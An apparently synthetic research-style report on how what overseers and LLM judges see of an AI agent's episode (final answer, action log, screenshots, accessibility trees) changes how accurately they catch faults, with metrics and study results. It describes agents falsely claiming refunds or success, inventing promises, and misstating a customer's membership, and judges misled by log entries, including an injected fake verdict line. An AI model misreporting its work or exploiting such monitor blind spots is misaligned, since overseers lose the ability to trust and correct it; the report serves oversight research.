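# What overseers are shown of an AI agent's work, and how it changes the accuracy of their judgments

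## What can an overseer be shown of an agent's episode, and how is its judgment scored?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling software tools, clicking through web pages or editing files, then reading the result and choosing the next step. An episode is one run on one task, from the user's instruction to the agent's last message. An overseer decides whether the work is right, either after the run or sometimes during it. The overseer may be a person or a second language model, which researchers call a judge. It rarely sees the whole episode, and its verdict can depend heavily on which part it sees.

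*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent handling a refund has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, pay the authorised amount and write a reply. If the agent skips the eligibility check but the customer happens to be entitled to the refund, the agent still pays the right amount and sends the same reply, word for word. An overseer who reads only the reply cannot tell this episode from a correct one, but one who reads the list of actions can, provided they know that the check was compulsory.

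An overseer can be shown the agent's final answer, which is its last message to the user. It can also be shown the action log, which lists the agent's tool calls, clicks and keystrokes in order, with or without their results. A log without results can show that the agent looked up an order, but not what the order said. An agent that works on a screen also leaves screenshots, and often accessibility trees, which are structured text descriptions of the buttons, fields and labels on a page, originally for screen readers. Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and a developer can show this text in full, summarise it or hide it. The overseer can also be shown the environment state, meaning the database records, files, pages and settings as the agent left them. Summaries can be written after the episode. One judge that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested on web episodes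 in *AgentRewardBench* never receives the pages, only another model's account of what changed from each page to the next.

These records can contradict one another. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, although the database contains no such refund. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge accepted the episode as a purchase.

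A view is the part of an episode that the overseer receives or can look up. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) compared four views of agents that read patient records and order drugs and tests. The first view held the task and the final answer. The second added the agent's tool calls, the third the record system's responses, and the fourth the agent's reasoning. Since each view adds one kind of record, that record is the obvious cause of any change in the verdicts, as long as nothing else changes.

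Judges in actual use get different combinations of evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such judges. WebVoyager's judge gets screenshots and the final answer but no action log. WebJudge gets the action log and selected screenshots, but the final answer is deliberately left out because the agent may have made up its closing claims. The paper's own Universal Verifier gets all three kinds of evidence.

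### Why study overseers who see less?

One reason is the time that review takes. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected desktop episodes with a median of 121 steps and a screenshot for each step. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 of the mismatched episodes, an average of 15 minutes each.

AI safety researchers want to know whether an overseer who is weaker than the agent, or who knows less about what it did, can still judge it correctly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Their "sandwiching" experiments use tasks at which a model beats ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts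 check the results only at the end. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to put an overseer at a disadvantage: lower general capability, missing information, missing tools and missing access to reasoning. Experiments that vary what overseers are shown mostly withhold information. Other experiments vary capability. *FormalJudge* (2026), for example, pairs judges and agents of 7 to 72 billion parameters in every combination.

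A result for one disadvantage, or one kind of overseer, may not carry over to another. When Carro and colleagues let human judges read a debate between two models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Overseers also don't always make full use of the access they have. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

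### What an experiment can vary

An experimenter can change what the overseer has to do as well as what it sees. Two conditions in Advani's study cut the view, one by removing the agent's closing message and the other by removing everything the agent wrote, which leaves the user's requests and the tool outputs. Two more show the whole episode but tell the judge to work through a checklist or to go turn by turn before deciding. Mohammadi varied the view and the instruction independently, so that one judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, while another saw only the reply but had to check each step. Without such a design, it is hard to tell whether a judge did better because it saw more or because its instructions told it where to look.

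Overseers can also be given tasks other than reaching a pass-or-fail verdict. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the overseer has to find consequential choices the agent made without telling the user and point to the evidence for each.

Overseers can also be given different amounts of time or, if they are language models, computation. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Mohammadi ran a language-model judge three times per episode and took the majority verdict, which raised the time per episode from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds.

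Some comparisons change several things at once. For example, a direct judge receives a fixed view in one request, while a judge with tools chooses which screenshots or log entries to open. The judge with tools may see different evidence and also spend longer on it, so a difference in their accuracy has at least two possible explanations.

### Where the true outcome comes from

The experimenter needs to know what really happened before calling a verdict wrong. Each of the three common ways of finding out has its own errors, which affect the overseer's score.

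The easiest way to score an overseer's judgment is to compare it with a programmatic check of the environment's final state. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote customer-service tasks with only one correct final database, and had a program compare the agent's database with it. They note that passing this check may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can issue a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such episodes "corrupt success". An overseer that correctly rejects one is scored as wrong. A state check can also pass an agent that does nothing, for example when the correct response is to refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline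 tasks.

Rule-based checks can also reject successful episodes. In *AgentRewardBench*, the official checks of several web benchmarks accepted only 55.9% of the episodes that experts considered successful. In one task, the agent had to name the national park nearest to Maine's largest city, and the checker rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only those three words.

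A second way is to plant the fault. The experimenter changes one thing in a correct episode and so knows exactly what is wrong and where. Ghafouri made 416 faulty episodes from 193 verified ones, with faults such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient, and added 60 harmless edits to check whether judges were reacting to the fault or just to the editing. Each faulty episode has a correct counterpart, which allows a stricter measure, paired discrimination. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the work. People recorded themselves carrying out two closely related instructions, and the researchers swapped the recordings, so that competent work was paired with the wrong instruction. The labels still needed human review. Of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions, which were supposed to match, the researchers dropped 327 because they could not resolve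 reviewers' concerns.

Planted faults give the clearest labels, but they differ from the faults that agents commit on their own. Mohammadi planted six types in equal numbers. When a real model then ran 60 episodes at the same support desk, the automatic checks found 13 faulty ones, and in all 13 the fault was stopping too early. The checks could not detect two of the six types, so the real mix may have been wider. Planted faults are therefore useful for testing what an overseer can catch, but they are a poor guide to how much it would catch in practice.

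The third way is to ask experts. For *AgentRewardBench*, six specialists labelled 1,302 web episodes, and on a subset with a second annotator, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. That agreement is high, but the labels can still be wrong, so a judge that disagrees with them in a tenth of cases is not necessarily wrong that often. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge episodes first alone and then with their verifier's reasoning. The annotators reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. They may have missed real failures the first time, or the verifier's reasoning may have misled them into seeing failures that weren't there. Rosset and colleagues favour the first explanation, which seems likelier for mistakes visible in a screenshot, but the experiment cannot rule out the second.

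Experts also need to know whether they are judging the process or the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall has followed a good process without completing the purchase. Rosset and colleagues therefore ask for a separate label for each. On 593 web episodes from a GPT-5 agent, their verifier judged the process good in 79.4% and the outcome good in 71.0%. The benchmark's own judge had passed 90.6%.

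### Counting the errors

An overseer that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. A missed failure is a failed or harmful episode that it accepts. A false alarm is a correct episode that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 100 episodes:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct episodes | 76 | 4 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Failed episodes | 8 (missed failures) | 12 | 20 |

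The overseer's plain accuracy is 88%, only 8 points more than it would score by accepting every episode. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven mix of correct and failed episodes by averaging the accuracy on each kind. The overseer is right about 76 of 80 correct episodes (95%) and 12 of 20 failed ones (60%), so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%. Accepting or rejecting every episode would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

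Precision and recall are calculated for one class, here failures. Recall is the share of failures that the overseer rejects (12 of 20, or 60%). Precision is the share of its rejections that are failures (12 of 16, or 75%). Precision changes with how common failures are, even if the overseer's behaviour stays the same.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The overseer's judgments match the true labels on 88% of episodes. The overseer accepts 84% of episodes, and 80% should be accepted. If it accepted that share at random, its judgments would match the true labels on 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 70.4%, of episodes on average. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), which is about 0.59.

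The choice of measure can change which overseer looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms; the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better overall, and they prove that it is better for their purpose, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. That factor is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so a real gap of ten points would show up as about six points with the first and five with the second. Whether the two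 error rates should count equally, as they do in balanced accuracy, depends on what the verdicts are for. A company that pays someone to look into every alarm might reasonably prefer the second judge because it raises fewer false ones.

Both error rates are worth having because a single agreement score such as kappa doesn't show when one falls and the other rises. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on a newer model, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10% on one set of episodes, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Kappa improved modestly, from 0.31 to 0.43.

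Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it measures consistency with another labeller and can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare class well. This objection is strongest when the truth is known exactly. Kappa is still useful if only human labels are available, because it lets us compare a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other. On one set of episodes, the Universal Verifier's outcome kappa against human labels was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57.

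Papers differ on what they call a "false positive". *AgentRewardBench* and Rosset and colleagues treat success as the positive class, so their false positive is a failure that the judge let through. Mohammadi and Ghafouri treat the fault as positive, so theirs is a correct episode that the judge flagged. The overseer in the table above has eight false positives and 90% precision under the first convention, but four false positives and 75% precision under the second. A reader who carries a "low false-positive rate" from one paper to another could conclude the reverse of what the researchers found. From here on, this report therefore uses "missed failure" and "false alarm", whatever a paper's own usage.

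## What can be judged from the final answer alone, and what does the action log add?

A judge can detect a fault from the final answer alone only if the fault changes that answer. Mohammadi's support-desk study shows how a judge that reads only final answers can still appear to catch faults that don't affect them.

### The support desk and its six faults

The simulated desk has seven tools and a written procedure that ends in a refund or, if the customer isn't eligible, a handover to a human colleague. In two of the six kinds of case, the shop owes a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent must hand the case over because the return window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to somebody else or the shop has already refunded it.

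In the main experiment, the agent is a fixed script that handles every case correctly, not a language model. To plant a fault, a second program makes one edit to the script's list of tool calls and runs the list again, so every tool result in the log comes from the simulated desk. The payment tool is designed to accept refunds for orders the agent never checked, because refusing them would produce a visible error when the check was skipped.

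Mohammadi planted six types of fault, 50 of each, and added 100 correct episodes. In the faulty episodes the agent does one of the following:

- looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy
- asks for the policy on a product code that it made up
- refunds the order without checking eligibility
- checks eligibility but refunds the full price when a restocking fee applies
- stops early and tells the customer that it is still looking into the matter
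- does everything right but adds an invented promise to the reply, such as a courier collection the next morning

The first four types, 200 episodes in all, leave the final answer word for word as it was in the correct episode.

### Why some faults are out of reach

If the agent skips the eligibility check, as in the earlier example, but the customer is entitled to the refund anyway, the agent gives the same reply it would have given after checking. A judge that sees only the request and the final answer therefore receives identical text in both cases.

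A judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the final answer is equally likely to flag both episodes, because the text it sees is the same in each. This is true even if its verdicts vary at random. On average, it will therefore flag faulty episodes exactly as often as their correct counterparts, whatever the model's size, training or prompt. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that can look up the payment record.

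Paired discrimination measures how far a judge gets beyond this. Take n faulty episodes, each with its correct counterpart. Let f be 1 if the judge flags the faulty episode and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the same for the counterpart. Then

paired discrimination = (1/n) × Σ (f − c) = (a − b) / n

where a is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty episode and b is the number in which it flags only the correct one. A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

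For invented promises, paired discrimination was much lower than recall. The judge that read only final answers flagged 25 of the 50 episodes with an invented promise, a recall of 50%. In 15 of those 25 cases, it also flagged the original reply, before the promise was added. It flagged only the faulty episode in 10 pairs and only the correct one in 2, so its paired discrimination is (10 − 2) / 50, or +0.16.

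### What the same model caught with each view

The table compares two judges built on the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B). One saw the request and the final answer and judged the answer. The other saw every step and checked each one against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the final answer change? | Final answer only: recall | Final answer only: paired discrimination | Full log: recall | Full log: paired discrimination |
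|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second order lookup instead of policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| No eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Wrong refund amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The judge that saw only the final answer also raised false alarms on 33 of the 100 correct episodes. A careless prompt probably doesn't explain this, because the prompt told the judge that unseen steps are not evidence of failure. The judge that saw the full log raised no false alarms, but with only 100 correct episodes, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would matter where faults are rare.

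The first judge flagged about three quarters of the unchecked and wrong refunds because it tended to flag refunds, correct or not, so its recall is not evidence that it could detect mistakes about money. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct handovers for closed windows, non-refundable items or other people's orders. A wrong refund amount can occur only in restocking cases, and a skipped check was planted only where the shop owed a refund, so both faults appeared only in the kinds of case that the judge often flagged anyway.

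When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt in October on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four unchanged types fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

Recall is misleading even when faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing handover are separated from those that did no visible damage. The final-answer judge flagged 84% of the first group and 45% of the second, which suggests that it is better at catching serious faults. Pairing reduces these figures to +0.39 and +0.05, and all of the +0.39 comes from the early stops, where the reply itself shows that nobody has settled the request.

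### Was it the evidence or the instruction?

These two judges differed in their instructions as well as in their views. To separate the two, Mohammadi ran all four combinations in one session, after publishing predictions for them. For the 200 faults that leave the final answer unchanged, paired discrimination was:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees request and final answer | 0.00 | −0.01 |
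| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The top row is what we would expect from the argument. The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, where the model gave different verdicts on identical text. Telling a judge to check steps it can't see doesn't help. The judge needed the log to catch these faults, and the log accounts for most of the gain.

The instruction accounts for the remaining 0.31, all of it from two types of fault. When the judge saw every step but was told to report only problems with the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. Perhaps the judge treated a wrong payment as evidence against the reply and a pointless lookup as irrelevant to it. An overseer who wants to know about such procedural slips evidently has to ask about them.

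The two judges with the full log raised no false alarms on 141 correct episodes, while the two without it raised false alarms on 23% and 16% of them. So the log also helped judges accept correct work, presumably because the steps gave them evidence for the reply.

### What the log did not fix

The judge missed invented promises even when it was shown the whole log. In one episode, the agent ended its reply by telling the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, but no tool result mentioned any subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found each correct, and accepted the episode with a stated confidence of 0.92.

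In its explanations, the judge discussed the reply in at least 39 of the 41 cases where it missed a promise, so it hadn't simply overlooked the replies. In at least 11 cases, it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The only wording it caught consistently was an invented €10 voucher, which it flagged all 8 times. It flagged the other three promises once in 42 episodes combined. Because the test used just four sentences, the 18% recall depends heavily on how often the voucher came up.

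Taking a majority vote over three runs didn't help, because most of the errors were the same each time. Of the 42 promises the vote missed, 32 weren't flagged in any of the three runs.

The log didn't help a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, tell faulty episodes from correct ones. It flagged 397 of the 400 episodes, including every correct one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still named the right step in 222 of its 297 detections, so it could often locate a fault but couldn't recognize when there was none. Results from one prompt and one model don't show whether size was the problem.

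### From planted faults to an agent's own mistakes

The perfect scores come from one simulated shop, one small model and faults that each break one rule. In 75 of the episodes, the agent also refunds too much while its reply gives the authorised amount, an artefact that arises because the program planted the fault but kept the original text. A real agent would probably state what it had paid, as the 14B model did in all 20 of its refund replies when Mohammadi let it run the desk itself.

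Those 60 model-run episodes are the best check on how far the result generalizes, and they give much weaker support for using the log. Of the 13 episodes that the automatic checks marked as faulty, the judge with only the final answer flagged 11, and the step-checking judge with the full log flagged 6. Of the other 47, the final-answer judge flagged 18 and the full-log judge flagged 4. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 73% for the final-answer judge and 69% for the full-log judge.

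Thirteen faulty episodes are far too few to rank the judges, and the same model was both agent and judge. The labels are also incomplete, because the automatic checks don't count a redundant lookup as a fault. All 4 apparent false alarms with the full log were episodes in which the agent repeated a call. In all 7 misses, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request. Agents in other benchmarks often do this too. Advani found that 45% of failed airline episodes and 48% of failed retail episodes ended with a claim of success. The planted early stops instead contained an obvious holding message, and the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 in the same session.

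### How often do agents succeed by breaking the rules?

*Beyond Task Completion* examined how often agents on τ-bench commit faults that leave the result intact. A GPT-5 judge read the company policy, the expected solution and the full transcript of each episode. It then checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data correctly, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

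Of the episodes that the benchmark counted as successes, about 27% for GPT-5 and up to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 failed at least one of these tests. Disqualifying the rule-breaking successes also changed the ranking of agents. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the benchmark's own score but trailed it by 16% to 27% after the disqualifications.

One episode shows how a violation can pass a benchmark's checks. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing a Gold member, which the colleague would have had no reason to doubt. The agent passed because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged, as the benchmark required.

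The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, which is good evidence that the violations were real. They didn't check the successes the judge had accepted in the same way, so the study doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. No judge in the study saw only the agent's last message, so the study measures what a check of the outcome misses, and its results can't be compared directly with Mohammadi's. Many of the violations were false statements to the customer, such as a free 48-hour cancellation window that isn't in the policy. An overseer who read the agent's messages alongside the policy could catch those without seeing any tool calls. To catch the false Gold membership, an overseer would have to compare the note with the account lookup.

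Other studies give lower rates. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,135 episodes that had passed their task's check and found a faulty process in 9.3% of them, such as writing data before resolving an ambiguity or ignoring an error and carrying on. Its labels matched human ones on 280 of 300 episodes. For coding agents, *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7% of passing episodes as "lucky passes", which are correct fixes reached through a weak or brittle process that needn't break any rule. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. The definitions differ too much for these rates to be averaged or ranked, but none of these studies found the problem negligible overall.

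### Do stronger judges make better use of the log?

The closest parallel to Mohammadi's comparison with a stronger model is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research and write it up. The study looked for four flaws in that research: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and choosing which results to report after seeing the test scores. For each flaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It judged every project twice, once from the finished paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

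When the judge saw only the paper, it flagged 47.0% of flawed projects and 44.3% of sound ones, which is close to guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of flawed projects and 30.0% of sound ones, and its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. The gain was largest for data leakage, which the researchers had planted by including the test data in the training data and editing the logs to match. The judge flagged 47% of the leaking projects and 56% of the clean ones from the paper alone, compared with 83% of the leaking projects and 22% of the clean ones when it also had the logs and code.

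This supports Mohammadi's main result in a different field and with a better model. But the judge received logs and code at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to the log alone. The false alarm rate was also much higher, at three in every ten sound projects compared with none in 100. Research projects are longer and messier than a six-step refund, and whether a benchmark is suitable is partly a matter of opinion.

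Strong judges can also flag far too many ordinary logs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, several models without special training, including GPT-5.4, flagged 42% to 50% of episodes, although only 14.8% had a faulty process. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, flagged 18.2% after training on labelled examples and still found 81% of the faulty episodes. The untrained judges were apparently poor at distinguishing important irregularities from unimportant ones.

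Judges can also miss violations that are plainly visible in the transcript. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each episode, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. The model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program had found by matching tool calls against forbidden actions. When it was also given the services' audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The paper describes this as a failure of "trajectory-opaque" judging, which is misleading because the judge could see the agent's whole trajectory. The judge failed to apply a fixed rule reliably to a long text, and it sometimes produced reasons to excuse what the agent had done.

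A program is the obvious way to check rules that someone can write down exactly. Mohammadi's checker, which had eight such rules, caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct episodes. It caught none of the redundant lookups or invented promises, because none of its rules covered them.

### Which parts of the log matter?

Logs vary in what they record, and one that reveals a failure may not contain enough to explain it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in workflows that had to update a specific record. Early on, a component picked a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later the system updated that record, and a final check reported the mismatch. The study then tested whether five frontier models could tell if something had gone wrong and identify the step where it started.

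With the full log, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the step where the planted fault began in 97.2% of cases, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to the fields that common monitoring formats keep. The models still recognised failures almost perfectly, since the failed final check remained visible, but none found the original step in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always picked the step where the damage appeared. In a separate test that removed only the content of the agent's decisions, every model scored zero. On logs of failures that agents had produced themselves, the models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases, even with the full log, so high scores on planted faults are again a poor predictor of performance in practice.

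Zhu and Pu also built pairs of logs that were identical in every visible detail, although the fault had started at different steps. Mohammadi's argument applies to causes here. No judge can tell the two cases apart, so the right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient, which the prompt allowed. When the identical logs held little information, no model named a cause. When they were rich in detail but lacked the deciding fact, Claude Opus 5 named one anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. A longer log can thus make a judge more confident even when it lacks the evidence needed to identify the cause.

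A log can make verdicts worse. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), an agent generated video clips, and a judge looked at frames from each clip together with the agent's log. If the judge rejected a clip, the agent had up to four rounds to repair it. The log contained only a plan and a status line reporting success, yet the judge accepted 72% of failed clips on first review. The agent never repaired those, and only 28% of the final clips were good. Hiding the log from the judge raised the share of good final clips to 86%.

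The status line meant that the video tool had run without an error, but the judge treated it as evidence about the picture. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, was misled less often and accepted 25% of failed clips when given the same log. When the researchers added a line to the log that presented a weaker model's verdict on the clip as a tool result, the larger judge accepted 69% of failed clips.

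At the support desk, the judge had to assess whether the agent had followed the procedure, and the log recorded this. In the video task, the evidence was in the frames, and the log added only claims about them. An overseer who receives a log therefore needs to know which entries record what happened and which only repeat someone's opinion of it.

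## Do screenshots or text descriptions of the screen make for better judgments?

A screenshot and an accessibility tree of the same page at the same moment can give a judge different evidence. The screenshot shows what a person would have seen, including layout, colours and pictures. The tree gives the exact text and values instead. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) explains that the tree also includes elements that are hidden or off the screen.

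Either format can leave out the detail that reveals a failure. Suppose an agent fills in a long order form and enters the wrong delivery date near the bottom. If the last screenshot shows only the top of the form, a judge can't see the mistake, but the tree may contain the field and its exact value. A tree is little help when the task depends on an image. In one web task that Rosset and colleagues rechecked, the agent had to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with an image of a phone screen. A tree might give the item's title and a caption, but not the kind of screen in the image. Seeing the image doesn't guarantee the right verdict, since the benchmark's own annotators had screenshots of the episode and still marked it as a success.

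### Which format worked better on web pages?

*AgentRewardBench* has the most direct comparison. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,106 of its 1,302 episodes. Nine shared one prompt, which contained the user's goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and either the final tree or the final screenshot. Two followed an older design that pairs the agent's thoughts and actions with either the final screenshot or another model's caption of it. The last was the judge that reads only summaries of page changes.

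GPT-4o with the tree had the highest precision of any judge, at 69.8%. Precision here means the share of accepted episodes that experts also considered successful, so about three in ten of the episodes it accepted were failures.

The table shows approximate error rates for the judges that used the shared prompt, calculated from their published precision and recall and the roughly 295 successes among the 1,106 episodes. It leaves out Llama 3.3, which can't read images.

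| Judge model | Final tree: missed failures | Final tree: false alarms | Final screenshot: missed failures | Final screenshot: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 17% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 14% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 10% | 17% | 14% |

All four models raised fewer false alarms with the tree, by 3 to 8 points. Missed failures hardly changed, except that GPT-4o mini missed more with the tree. Balanced accuracy was about 2 points higher with the tree for every model.

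The tree helped most on WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software. Of the 37 successful episodes there, the four models accepted 32 to 35 with the tree and 28 to 30 with the screenshot. On VisualWebArena, the screenshot improved only Claude's precision, from 61.0% to 64.8%, even though the tasks depend on pictures. The other three models did slightly worse with it. One possible reason is that the last screenshot often doesn't show the picture the agent had to choose.

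Lù and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini both formats together, and its balanced accuracy was practically the same as with the screenshot alone. With both, it missed about 18% of failures and raised false alarms on 18% of successes, compared with 16% and 22% with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues conclude that more information distracts the judge, because precision was 62.1% with both formats and 64.5% with the screenshot alone, but the error rates don't really support this.

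Without screenshots or text descriptions, the judge still had the agent's actions and reasoning. It missed 17% of failures, about as many as it did with screen evidence, but rejected 26% of successes. Screen evidence therefore mainly helped this model recognise correct work, as the full log did in Mohammadi's support-desk study.

### When the judge believes the agent

Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of mistakes made by a GPT-4o judge. In two of them, the judge accepted the agent's own account of the screen. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent reasoned that this was the right product, and the judge agreed. In another episode, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrongly wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

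The paper attributes the first mistake to the judge's lack of screenshots. But the judge needed a screenshot from before the agent left the grid of products for a single product's page, so the final screenshot probably wouldn't have helped.

The other two kinds of mistake have little to do with format. In one, the judge overlooks part of the instruction, as when an agent put cereal in the cart but didn't buy it. In the other, the judge misreads an action. One agent found the driving time a user had asked for but reported that the task was impossible. A judge with the screenshot saw the driving time on the page and marked the episode a success, even though the user never got an answer.

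The paper gives examples of these mistakes but no counts, so it isn't clear how common each one is. All nine judges with the shared prompt saw the agent's reasoning, whichever format they received. If they relied heavily on the reasoning, the experiment would understate how much the format matters.

### Have newer judges overtaken these results?

Newer judges have clearly exceeded 70% precision. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested WebJudge, which reads the action log and selected screenshots, on the same benchmark. On the WebArena tasks, WebJudge using o4-mini reached 81.2% precision, compared with 70.2% for the best of the judges that shared a prompt. But it accepted only 58.0% of successful episodes, while that earlier judge accepted 89.1%. WebJudge-7B, a smaller model trained for judging, was more balanced, with 77.5% precision and 72.3% of successes accepted.

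*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested much newer models on 292 of the benchmark's episodes, giving them the final tree and no screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.3% precision, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 81.1%, so a judge can exceed the old ceiling without screenshots. These judges were also much stricter. Opus 5.5 accepted only about 3% of failures but rejected 46% of successes, and GPT-5.6 accepted 7% of failures and rejected 35% of successes.

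Much of that strictness seems to come from the judges' high threshold for acceptance. If we pick one successful and one failed episode at random, Opus 5.5 gives the successful one the higher score 93% of the time. With a lower threshold, the judges would therefore accept many of the successful episodes they now reject, but they would also accept more failed ones.

Some of the rejected "successes" may also have been failures. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 episodes that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successful and judged that 8 had failed. The sample is small and relies on one person's opinion, but errors at that rate would make a strict judge look worse than it is.

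### How many frames does a judge need?

All nine judges with the shared prompt saw at most the final state of the screen. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested what happens when a judge sees more of the episode. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 phone episodes from 59 apps. Human annotators labelled 492 of the episodes as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers ran six judge designs with five models each. They took five designs from earlier benchmarks and built a simpler sixth so that they could change one input at a time. This sixth judge receives up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots and no interface trees.

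Going from the final frame alone to 48 frames raised this judge's accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. The approximate error rates, again converted from precision and recall, show where the gain came from:

| Judge model | One frame: missed failures | One frame: false alarms | 48 frames: missed failures | 48 frames: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 18% | 14% | 5% |
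| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 12% | 15% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 23% | 12% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 14% | 14% |

The extra frames mostly prevented false alarms, and only Claude also caught noticeably more failures. The drop in false alarms makes sense because an agent may finish a task and then move on to another screen. In one episode, the agent created the folder the user wanted and then navigated elsewhere, so the last frame showed a different location and judges concluded that the agent had failed. Wang and colleagues looked at the 48 episodes that at least four of the five older designs got wrong when running on GPT-5 mini. The most common cause of these errors was relying too much on the last frame, with 12 cases.

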